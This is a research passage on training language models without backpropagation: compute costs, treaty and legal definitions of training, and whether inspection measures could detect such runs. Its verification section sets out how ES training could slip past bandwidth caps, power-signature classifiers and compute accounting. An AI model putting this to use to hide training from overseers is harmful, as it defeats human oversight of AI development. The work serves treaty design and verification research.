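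| Reinforcement learning | ES with 100 updates, Qwen3-4B (Hoy and colleagues) | 3.7× | Ahead of GRPO on 3 of 4 tasks | Measured |
| Reinforcement learning | ES with 300 updates, Qwen3-4B (Hoy and colleagues) | 11× | Ahead of GRPO on 4 of 4 tasks | Measured |
| Pretraining | KronZO, GPT-2 Small (Allaire and colleagues) | About 33× | Loss of 6.95, against 3.50 | Inferred |
| Pretraining | SOMA with 256 experts (Chaubard and colleagues) | Over 800× in GPU-hours | Loss of 1.71, against 1.02 | Inferred |
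| Local rules | SOLO with two blocks, 2 billion weights (Yin and colleagues) | 1.11–1.13× | Perplexity of 21.6, against 20.9 | Measured |
| Local rules | Mono-Forward, small image networks (Spyra) | As low as 0.59× in energy | Higher accuracy | Measured |

Most of these figures understate the compute that forward-only training would need to match backpropagation, because the forward-only run stopped at a worse result. The reinforcement learning comparisons by Hoy and colleagues are the main exception. In those, matching GRPO on all four tasks probably takes between 3.7 and 11 times as much compute as GRPO itself.

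A party limited strictly to forward passes could not take advantage of SOLO's low cost, because each block runs its own backward pass.

### A party with an open-weight model

Suppose a party downloads a strong open-weight model released in 2026, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The party can run as many forward passes as its compute allows, but no backward passes.

Its best option is ES on tasks that a program can score automatically, such as maths problems and code with tests. Suppose the model uses 30 billion weights for each token, each answer is 10,000 tokens long, and the party generates 600,000 answers, the number in Hoy and colleagues' 100-update runs. The total is:

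600,000 × 10,000 × 2 × (30 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

If each chip sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, this takes 1,000 chip-hours, or about four days on ten chips. Pretraining Llama 3 70B took an estimated 17,500 times as much compute. So for a single narrow task, ES can need several times as much compute as GRPO and still use a small fraction of what pretraining takes.

Improving the model across many fields would take far more compute. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training, so any estimate has to assume a figure. If a developer's reinforcement learning takes 10% as much compute as pretraining, matching it with ES, which needs 3.7 to 11 times as much compute, would take 37% to 110% as much as pretraining. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, ES would take 3.7 to 11 times as much as pretraining. These figures also assume that a ratio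 from four small tasks holds for a much larger programme, which no one has tested.

Forward passes are much less useful for teaching the model from new text. Supervised fine-tuning without backpropagation takes a lot of compute and produces a less accurate model, and continuing the model's pretraining would probably have the same noise problem as pretraining from scratch. The party could still put new documents into the model's input or connect it to a search engine.

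The party could probably get most of the improvement that GRPO would bring on a narrow, automatically scored task, using one to about ten times as much compute as GRPO, but little of what more pretraining would add. The gain on narrow tasks matters less if the model has little room left to improve, and the developer of a strong open-weight model has usually done a good deal of post-training already. In Ba and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.8% of the school maths problems. GRPO raised that by only half a percentage point, and ES lowered it by 0.8 points.

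### New capability and drawn-out skill

Training can raise a benchmark score by making a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. A new capability would instead let the model solve problems it would otherwise fail however many times it tried. The usual way to tell the two apart is to give the original model many attempts at each problem.

By that test, most of the measured improvement comes from drawing out skill the model already had. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 70.3% of Ba and colleagues' school maths problems with one attempt each and 96.4% with 32 attempts each. ES raised the single-attempt score to 73.2% and GRPO raised it to 78.1%, both well below what the original model reached with 32 attempts.

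*Neural Thickets* shows that drawing out a skill can take little searching. Its RandOpt method makes thousands of randomly perturbed copies of a model, scores each one, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on each answer, without updating the model step by step. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. On Countdown puzzles, a model with 7 billion weights reached 70% accuracy after 3.2 minutes on 200 GPUs, or about 11 GPU-hours.

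Much of RandOpt's advantage came from voting over 50 answers to each question, while the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison answered once. With voting, PPO, GRPO and ES all reached about 79% on the same puzzles. RandOpt failed almost completely on models with random weights, which fits the idea that it finds skills that pretraining has already made easy to reach.

Some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On school maths, RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by about 31 points. Of these, 19.0 came from problems the model had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had previously got wrong. Much of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting.

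Another reason for caution is that most of the ES results come from Qwen models. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that training some Qwen models on random or misleading rewards could still improve their maths scores. *Neural Thickets* offers a partial explanation. On some tasks, most random changes to the weights raise accuracy, so an update in a roughly arbitrary direction can help. Repeating the ES runs with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depended on the real rewards.

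ES seems to extend what a model can solve, but only slightly. *Beyond the Best Guess* reports that after reinforcement learning, the model failed every attempt at some problems the original model could solve, while ES reduced the number of problems never solved. In Ba and colleagues' tests, ES raised the average pass@32 by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The large improvements that Qiu and colleagues reported on ARC-AGI and Sudoku may include new capability, but a very low score on one attempt doesn't prove that the original model lacked the skill.

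A party can also get better results from a model without training it. On the hard maths tests, the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 47.7% with a single answer. Voting, which takes the most common of 32 answers, raised this by 14 points to 61.7%, and voting with the ES-trained model added another 3.6 points, reaching 65.3%. A treaty that restricts only training would not cover voting, which gave the larger gain.

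Reliability can still matter a great deal. If an agent has to complete 20 steps in a row and succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it finishes about 12% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%. Training that only makes a model's existing skills more reliable could therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

### Forgetting and larger models

The compute estimates may not hold for longer training, because the random drift under ES builds up. By the random-walk formula, a party that made ten times as many updates would need ten times as many copies per update to keep the drift the same, and so 100 times as much compute in total. It could instead make each step about a third as long, but then the model would learn more slowly.

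The harm from drift is also uncertain, because training on one task can help with another. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, ES training on other subjects raised chemistry accuracy from 63% to about 69% before the chemistry training began. A party that wanted several specialised skills could also avoid much of the forgetting by keeping a separate version of the model for each skill. The versions would take little storage space, because seeds and scores are enough to rebuild each one from the original model.

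It is also unclear how the results carry over to the largest models. The direct comparisons between ES and GRPO used models with at most about 9 billion weights, and the largest ES runs used models with 14 billion. Larger models may be easier to improve this way. *Neural Thickets* found that the share of random perturbations that helped rose with model size, in tests on models with up to 32 billion weights. But RandOpt's improvements appeared to level off in the larger models and with more perturbations. The paper suggests that further improvement might require searching farther from the original weights, where good solutions could be rare again.

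### What would change the ratio

Cheaper forward passes would help most where the gap is already small. If an inference-only chip made each FLOP cost a quarter as much, it would cancel out a cost ratio of 3.7 in reinforcement learning. MeZO would still cost about ten times as much as Adam in the OPT-13B comparison, and pretraining would see almost no difference. Low-precision arithmetic could have a similar effect. Sarkar and colleagues point out that ES can train a model directly in the number format it uses for inference, while backpropagation needs special care at low precision.

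EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues' method, already runs its perturbed copies at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batch inference, so removing the remaining overhead would make it only about 10% faster. Larger savings would have to come from learning as much from fewer answers.

Searching over far fewer parameters would reduce this error. *Neural Thickets* cites a 2026 study by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned maths reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. With 32 random directions, the error formula gives a relative squared error of 12/32, or about 0.4, for 13 parameters and more than 100 million for 4 billion. The scores would still be noisy because each copy answers only a limited number of questions, and 13 parameters may be too few for harder skills. But if the result holds more widely, the number of weights in a model would no longer be the main obstacle to training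 it on rewards without backpropagation.

Better reward signals would shift the ratio in the opposite direction. If developers could score each step of an answer separately, instead of giving every token the same credit, GRPO could reinforce only the steps that helped. ES would still combine all the scores into one number for each copy.

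## How treaty drafts and laws define training, and which methods each wording covers

A treaty's definition of training determines whether a party would break the treaty by improving an open-weight model with forward passes alone. No published treaty draft, law or bill appears to define training by the backward pass. Two detailed treaty drafts cover any method of optimising a model's weights. Laws in the European Union and the United States are mostly based on the number of operations used in training, whatever the method, and one US bill is based on a system's capabilities.

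### Treaty drafts

The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself.

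The words "or other search/learning methods" cover forward-only training. MeZO and evolution strategies are search methods, and forward gradients and local rules are learning methods by any ordinary reading.

Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty combines its definition of training with compute limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and would require parties to report runs of 10²² FLOP or more. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so a party that further trains an existing open-weight model would face the lower limit.

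In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a fuller agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It uses the same definition and limits but adds a whitelist of training techniques, maintained by the agreement's technical body. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on the whitelist, and US and Chinese inspectors would check the training code before a run began. A developer could not use ES at that scale until the technical body had approved it. But the whitelist applies only to training runs, so if training were defined by the backward pass, neither the whitelist nor the limits would cover a forward-only run.

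Both drafts also restrict research. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft covers research into better methods for creating frontier models, decentralised training methods, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. MeZO's memory savings and the seed-sharing scheme in ES could fall under the last two categories, so a party might need permission to develop such methods even where it could use existing ones freely. The definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and other techniques that leave the parameters unchanged.

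### Laws that count operations

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as part of its test for whether a model is general-purpose.

Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the computation that counts includes computation used for activities and methods meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital defines these by their purpose rather than by how they work, so it should cover perturbation trials as readily as backward passes.

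The EU AI Act may miss some training because its definition of a floating-point operation refers only to operations on floating-point numbers. Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model whose weights were all 8-bit integers. Read literally, the Act's definition would not count most of that training. American laws avoid this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations", and the two treaty drafts count operations in whatever format the developer uses.

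California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. That last phrase is broad enough to cover evolution strategies (ES), and probably also merging two models if the result differs materially from the original.

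New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and neither state's approach depends on a backward pass.

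According to Congress Docket, a 2025 US Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and would let the energy department propose another definition for Congress to approve.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these documents to defining training by the backward pass. The study, which outside experts wrote for the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting operations that update a model "through forward and backward propagation". But this phrase describes one category of computation in a guide to measurement, and the study's general rule starts by including everything that contributes directly to parameter updates. The study does not represent the European Commission's position.

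### A bill that goes by capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so it could cover a model before anyone had fine-tuned it, whatever the fine-tuning method.

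The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits. These include the ability to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), and the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

A capability test covers forward-only training, but it is harder to apply before a run, when there is no finished model to examine. Its boundaries are also uncertain. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the sponsors' press release attributes some of the banned traits to models already in use. This uncertainty matters more because the bill's criminal penalties are severe. They extend to reckless violations, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports prison terms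 of up to 20 years. The bill has not become law.

### Four possible wordings

A drafter who wants to define training by what the computer does has at least four options:

- **Backward pass:** the computation works back from a loss through every layer of the network.
- **Gradient:** the computation calculates a gradient and uses it to change weights.
- **Optimisation:** the computation searches for or learns better weights by any method, as in the two treaty drafts.
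- **Lasting change:** the computation leaves the model with different weights, whether or not it was looking for better ones.

| Method | Backward pass | Gradient | Optimisation | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the whole network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backpropagation with the lower layers frozen | Not if read strictly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MeZO and other zeroth-order fine-tuning | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
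| Evolution strategies | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Forward gradients | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Forward-forward and layer-wise losses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SOLO and other block-wise training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct feedback alignment | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive coding | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| RandOpt (keeping the best of many random copies) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
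| Averaging two models by a fixed recipe | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Averaging models after testing many recipes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An adapter that another network generates | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if added weights count |
| Rounding weights to a smaller format | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Prompting, or voting over several answers | No | No | No | No |

The second row's requirement that the backward pass go through every layer would, if read strictly, exclude some ordinary fine-tuning. Developers often freeze a model's lower layers and train only the upper ones, so the backward pass can stop partway down. Erben and colleagues avoid this by listing updates to partly frozen models among the operations that count as training. A treaty could instead refer to a pass back through more than one layer, which would also cover SOLO.

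The gradient wording covers MeZO and ES only if an estimate counts as a gradient, since both methods estimate one without calculating any derivative. Adding "or an estimate of a gradient" would cover both and remove any doubt about forward gradients. It would still not cover RandOpt, which doesn't estimate a gradient.

The optimisation wording covers every training method in the table, including those that are hard to classify under the first two wordings. Its coverage is uncertain only when the weights change without a search.

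### Merging and generated adapters

The simplest such change is to average the weights of two models. If one has weights of 0.4 and 3.0 and the other has 0.6 and 2.8, the merged model has 0.5 and 2.9. Merging two fine-tuned versions of the same original model can combine some of the skills of both. The program doesn't pass any data through the network or calculate a loss.

Merging models takes about two operations per weight. For a 70-billion-weight model, that is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, about as many as the model needs to process one token. A limit on the compute used for the merge would therefore have no effect. To regulate merging through a threshold, a treaty would have to count the compute that went into the original models.

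Erben and colleagues propose adding up the compute used to train a merged model without counting shared work twice. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, makes two specialised versions with 10²³ FLOP each, and merges them. Their method counts the base once and adds the two specialisations, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. They also warn that this total can exaggerate the merged model's capabilities, which don't rise in proportion to the added compute.

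Averaging model weights in fixed proportions is probably not optimisation, because nothing in the process compares one set of weights with another. If a developer tests hundreds of proportions and keeps the best, the process is a search over weights, and the treaty drafts would cover it even though it needs only forward passes.

In 2025, researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI built Text-to-LoRA, a network that reads a description of a task and, in a single forward pass, produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights that adapts another network to that task. Training Text-to-LoRA would itself count as a training run. Once trained, it produces each new adapter without any search, though someone could argue that it is applying a learned method of optimisation.

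The lasting-change wording covers adapters only if it includes weights that a developer adds as well as weights that a developer alters. Without the word "lasting", the rule could apply to ordinary use of some models, because they adjust a set of internal numbers as they read a text and discard them afterwards.

### Which operations count towards a threshold

A broad definition can still miss most of a run if the threshold counts only part of its arithmetic. Suppose a treaty limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP but counts only the FLOP in backward passes. The table shows how large different runs could grow before reaching the limit:

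| Type of run | Share of arithmetic in backward passes | Total FLOP when the count reaches 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 67% | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| PPO | 57% | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| GRPO | 40–50% | 2.0–2.5 × 10²³ |
| Half ES updates, half GRPO updates | 22–25% | 4.0–4.5 × 10²³ |
| ES or MeZO alone | 0% | No limit |

The shares come from each method's operation counts. The row for combined training is based on 32 generated answers per question for ES and 8 for GRPO, as in Ba and colleagues' main comparison.

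The undercount was much larger for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google's DeepMind trained through self-play in 2017. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and the training on that move about 10¹¹. If two thirds of the training arithmetic was in backward passes, a backward-only count would have included about 0.1% of the combined total. Erben and colleagues argue that the search should count because its results depended on the model's current state and were used directly in the next update.

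Under their proposed test for unclear cases, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. Scoring the perturbed copies in ES should meet the second condition, because each copy is a variation on the current model and its score helps determine the next update.

Other parts of the same guide are less suitable for forward-only methods. One criterion lets developers exclude operations whose outputs never enter a gradient computation. Taken literally, that would exclude almost all of the computation in ES. The guide also excludes "discarded branches", and a developer could argue that this covers the perturbed copies of the model. Referring to parameter updates instead of gradient computations would solve the first problem, and counting any discarded copy whose score affected an update would solve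 the second.

The formula for estimating compute causes another difficulty. Erben and colleagues use the usual one, 6 × weights × tokens, which assumes a forward and a backward pass. In Sarkar and colleagues' pretraining experiment, about a million copies of the model read the same 1,600 characters many times over in each update. Counting those characters once understates the arithmetic by a factor of about 22,000. Counting them every time a copy reads them overstates it threefold, because there was no backward pass.

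Erben and colleagues would also require a second estimate, based on the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. This estimate works for any training method, and a large mismatch between the two would reveal the problem. However, the study's main text recommends combining them with the geometric mean, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean. With a 22,000-fold mismatch, the geometric mean would still understate the total by a factor of about 150, and the harmonic mean by a factor of about 11,000. For forward-only training, the hardware-based estimate alone would be safer.

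Most forward-only methods need extra compute, so they reach a limit sooner under a treaty that counts all arithmetic. If reinforcement learning with GRPO took 10% as much compute as the pretraining of Llama 3 70B, ES would need roughly 2 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same work, based on the compute ratios in Hoy and colleagues' experiments. That is at least 20 times the drafts' post-training limit.

Some runs are too small for either draft to require reporting, whatever method they use. The earlier example of using ES to improve an open-weight model on one narrow task took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/28 of the reporting threshold in either draft. A GRPO run for the same task would also fall below the threshold. Because the drafts apply their limits to each run separately, a party could carry out many such runs without having to report them. One way to address this would be to add the compute used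 for later modifications to the original total, as SB 53 does.

### The case for a narrow test

A narrow test offers more certainty, because lawyers would seldom disagree about whether a program performs backward passes but might disagree about whether a process "optimises" a model. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that numerical limits prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. Their draft applies this argument to the amount of training, but the argument applies equally to the definition of training.

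A narrow test also causes few false alarms. Under an optimisation rule, a company that serves a model to millions of users might have to show that its forward passes were not part of a search. Companies often give two versions of a model to different groups of users and keep the one that performs better. This is loosely a search over weights with a population of two, so the computation that served both groups could count as training.

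The main argument for a narrow definition is that developers still train nearly all frontier models with backpropagation. It would therefore miss very little pretraining today, especially if drafters widened it slightly to cover SOLO.

The argument is weaker for post-training, where ES already comes close to GRPO on some tasks. It also relies on the choices developers make without the treaty. A treaty that restricted backpropagation but not ES would change those choices, since a method that costs 4 to 11 times as much may be worth using if the cheaper one is illegal.

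### The case for a broad test and what it would catch

Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of training compute gives developers an incentive to design systems that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that an agreement covering only machine learning could push researchers towards new kinds of AI outside the definition. They therefore define AI broadly, but accept that their definition may be too broad and say it needs refining to exclude harmless systems such as spellcheckers.

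A broad rule on training would cover a lot of ordinary work. The optimisation wording covers a shop updating its product recommendations every night, a hospital training a network to read scans, and a student fitting a small classifier on a laptop. The lasting-change wording also covers rounding a model's weights so that it fits on a phone, removing weights that contribute little, and merging parallel branches of the same model, which is a routine step in some large training runs.

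Reporting begins at 10²² FLOP in the treaty drafts, which would exempt most everyday training. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 28,000 hours to reach that threshold. A student's classifier or a nightly update to a shop's recommendations would normally use far less computation. Both drafts also allow exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

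But the threshold stops filtering out routine changes if the original model's compute counts towards the modified model's total. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the EU guidelines count it this way when a developer distils a model or quantises it (rounds its weights to a smaller number format). That makes sense when the developer only has to document or assess the model. Under a treaty that banned any weight change above a threshold, the same rule would prohibit a company from shrinking a large model that it could legally continue to run.

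The optimisation wording avoids most of this problem because rounding is not usually a search for better weights. A drafter could cover merging and generated adapters with a separate clause on changes intended to increase a model's capabilities. The compute count could exclude ordinary use by including only forward passes that a developer runs to choose or change weights. Forward passes run to serve customers would not count, even if the company later used customer feedback to choose between two versions.

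### Combining a broad rule with a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a precedent for combining the two approaches. Its *general purpose criterion* treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and keeps types and quantities consistent with that purpose. This rule applies however the chemical is made, unlike a backward-pass test, which depends entirely on how a developer makes a model.

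The Convention also has three *schedules*, lists of chemicals subject to declarations and inspections. Schedule 1 contains substances with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and each country may hold no more than one tonne in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, and a plant must declare them only if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year. The schedules guide inspections but don't limit what the Convention bans.

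Chlorine shows why both parts are necessary. It is on none of the schedules, and it is too common in water treatment and industry for routine inspections to be practical. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, and the Convention's inspectors have attributed several chlorine attacks in Syria to the Syrian armed forces. The general criterion also covered the Novichok nerve agents before they were on any list. Member states added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

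An AI treaty could follow the same pattern. The general rule would cover any process that changes a model's weights to increase its capabilities, except for permitted purposes and amounts. A schedule would set specific duties for each method. Its first entry would cover large runs with backward passes and require prior declaration and inspection of the code. ES and block-wise training could have their own entries, with thresholds based on total arithmetic. A new method would fall under the general rule from the start, and the parties could add it to the schedule once they understood what it could do.

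The Convention also requires plants that make more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals a year to declare themselves, and inspectors can visit them. An equivalent rule for AI would require large computing sites to declare themselves, whatever they run. Both treaty drafts already use a similar category, which covers clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

A list of training methods would need more frequent changes than the Convention's schedules of chemicals, because a chemical has a fixed structure that a laboratory can identify, while developers can combine training methods or create new variants. The general criterion depends on intent, which is hard to prove. Inspectors under the Convention spend most of their routine effort on declared sites and scheduled chemicals, and unlisted training methods could likewise get little attention.

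Frequent changes are easier to make in a list than in a treaty's main definitions. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the head of the technical body change compute thresholds immediately in an urgent case, and the change could last up to thirty days without the approval of the United States and China. This power does not cover the definition of a training run. If that definition depended on the backward pass and a forward-only method suddenly improved, both governments would have to accept new wording before the limits applied to that method.

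## Whether inspectors could detect forward-only training

A treaty's wording can cover evolution strategies (ES) without giving inspectors any way to notice an ES run. Researchers designed most proposed inspection measures with backpropagation in mind, and some rely on signs that only backpropagation produces. In their 2024 survey, Scher and Thiergart judged that network limits, power readings and inference-only chips depend on how developers currently build AI. They expected re-running declared work and letting inspectors read the code to remain useful if methods changed. Their assessment largely holds for forward-only training.

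### Chip location and compute accounting

Inspectors can visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could also report their own location by timing signals to servers in known places, but this would require better protection against tampering. Both approaches work whatever the chips compute, but inspectors would learn only where training could happen, not whether it did.

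Under *compute accounting*, the operator keeps a register of what every chip did, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the operator has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Forward-only training uses chip-hours like any other computation, usually more than backpropagation would.

This works better for larger runs. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a run at the treaty drafts' reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP would take about 28,000 chip-hours, or 12% of one day's total. The earlier example of using ES to improve a model on one narrow task would take 1,000 chip-hours, or 0.4%. The records may not be that precise. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a declared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ because chips repeat some operations to save memory.

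Total hours also don't show what kind of work was done. ES mostly consists of generating text, as does serving customers, so inspectors need another measure to tell the two apart.

### Memory use and traffic between machines

Sarkar and colleagues write that EGGROLL, their version of ES, "practically eliminates the barrier between inference and training". The engineering advantage they describe is that EGGROLL runs at nearly the speed of ordinary inference and needs similar resources. This similarity is a problem for any inspection measure that distinguishes training from inference by resource use.

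Inspectors could learn little from memory use about whether a MeZO or ES run is under way, because these methods don't need the activations, gradients and optimizer state that backpropagation normally stores. High memory use wouldn't prove that training was happening, because a model serving many users with long texts also fills a lot of memory.

The contents of memory are more informative. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests asking a machine for random pieces of the data it is supposed to hold and timing the reply. A machine that is supposed to hold a declared model would give wrong answers if the model's weights had changed. EGGROLL leaves the main weight matrices unchanged while the copies answer questions, but changes them at the end of every update. This memory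 check is at an early stage, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Traffic between machines has the same weakness as memory use. Scher and Thiergart suggested capping the bandwidth between pods, which are groups of about 128 chips. They based the cap on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Training it across several pods would require each pod to send about 131 gigabytes of gradients per second, while a pod doing inference needs only about 85 kilobytes per second for text. Newer methods of distributed training might reduce the gradient traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which would slow even that training about a hundredfold.

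The cap would have almost no effect on an evolution strategies (ES) run that exchanges only seeds and scores. With 30 copies of the model, each update would involve sending 240 bytes, which would take about 2 milliseconds at 125 kilobytes per second.

This also weakens compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart would let an operator use the cap as proof that a pod can't be part of a large training run, without anyone confirming what the pod is doing. That reasoning holds for training that exchanges gradients. If a treaty also restricts ES, inspectors would have to check the work inside each pod.

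Other forward-only methods differ in what they store and exchange:

| Method | Memory needed beyond inference | Data that copies of the model exchange per update |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Activations, gradients and optimizer state | Gradients, about the size of the model |
| MeZO and ES | Very little | Seeds and losses or scores |
| Forward gradients, basic version | A rate of change for each value in use | Seeds and slopes |
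| SOLO and other block-wise training | Activations for one block at a time, plus gradients | Gradients, about the size of the model |

Traffic limits would still work against SOLO, the method that came closest to backpropagation in pretraining. Its blocks don't pass gradients to one another, but when developers train several copies of the model at once, the copies have to combine their gradients for each block.

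### Power and activity readings

Inspectors could also monitor how hard each chip is working. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari reported a classifier that separates training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They collected these during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU: 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the readings from non-training runs as training.

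The paper's training workloads include image classifiers, GPT-2, ordinary and LoRA fine-tuning, models with 7 to 70 billion weights spread over several chips, and attempts to disguise such training. The paper describes none that used ES, MeZO or any other forward-only method, so the 98.2% figure measures how well the classifier recognises backpropagation.

Rahman and Tajdari included "forward-only execution" in one part of their study, but counted it as non-training. They ran the forward passes of an image network without the backward pass or the weight update. These runs made up 9 of the 286 non-training configurations in a test of whether a simpler measure, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves, could identify training. About 35% of the 286 fell within the range for training, so the simpler measure wasn't enough to identify it.

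They also argue that training will always be detectable because it takes three times as much energy per token as inference, and that an operator can avoid this only by giving up the weight update. This is true of backpropagation but not of ES, which updates the weights without a backward pass.

But ES does update the weights, and that might be detectable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer's update, not the backward pass. During the update the chip mostly moves data instead of calculating, so its power draw dips.

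Gargiulo and Kulp's training samples all used gradients, but MeZO and ES also have to rewrite the weights. MeZO does so four times per step, which might make it fairly easy to recognise. Standard ES rewrites them for each new copy of the model, while EGGROLL does so only once per update. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training sample included a complete update, but in the ES runs by Hoy and colleagues, each update followed 6,000 generated answers, so a five-second sample would probably contain only text generation.

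Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, monitored a chip continuously. The monitor learns the pattern of the declared work, not what training looks like, and raises an alarm when the chip does anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and it caught all 188 bursts of training in the middle of declared inference, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

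In principle, this approach is better suited to detecting forward-only training, because inspectors don't have to anticipate the method. If an ES update changes the current in a way that inference doesn't, the monitor should detect it. But the forward passes between updates may closely match the declared pattern, and Kimpson's recordings didn't include ES either. The recordings came from one chip running a small model with 168 million weights.

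The approach also requires a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Companies change their models and software often, so inspectors would have to keep making new recordings, and they would need access to the code each time to confirm what they were recording.

Researchers could test how well these monitors detect forward-only training by running ES and MeZO on the same equipment. Kimpson already suggests testing a monitor on work that inspectors know to be training, which could include ES runs. Until someone does this, the published accuracy figures don't support any claim about forward-only methods.

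### Recomputing declared outputs

Recomputation checks the results of the work rather than its side effects. The operator records each input, the output and the model that produced it. Inspectors rerun the declared model on a random sample of the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

ES has to change the weights to produce its results. The small network described earlier, with weights of 0.5 and 3, turns an input of 2 into an output of 3. If ES adds 0.001 to both weights, the output becomes about 3.007. An inspector who runs the same input through the declared weights gets 3, which doesn't match the recorded output. The same mismatch occurs with MeZO and with every copy in an ES population. Once the first update has changed the model, even an unperturbed copy no longer matches the original.

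A slightly altered language model often chooses the same words, so its text may not reveal the change. Inspectors therefore need to compare the numbers the model computes to choose those words. The operator can record a *hash* of these numbers, a short code that changes if any of them change.

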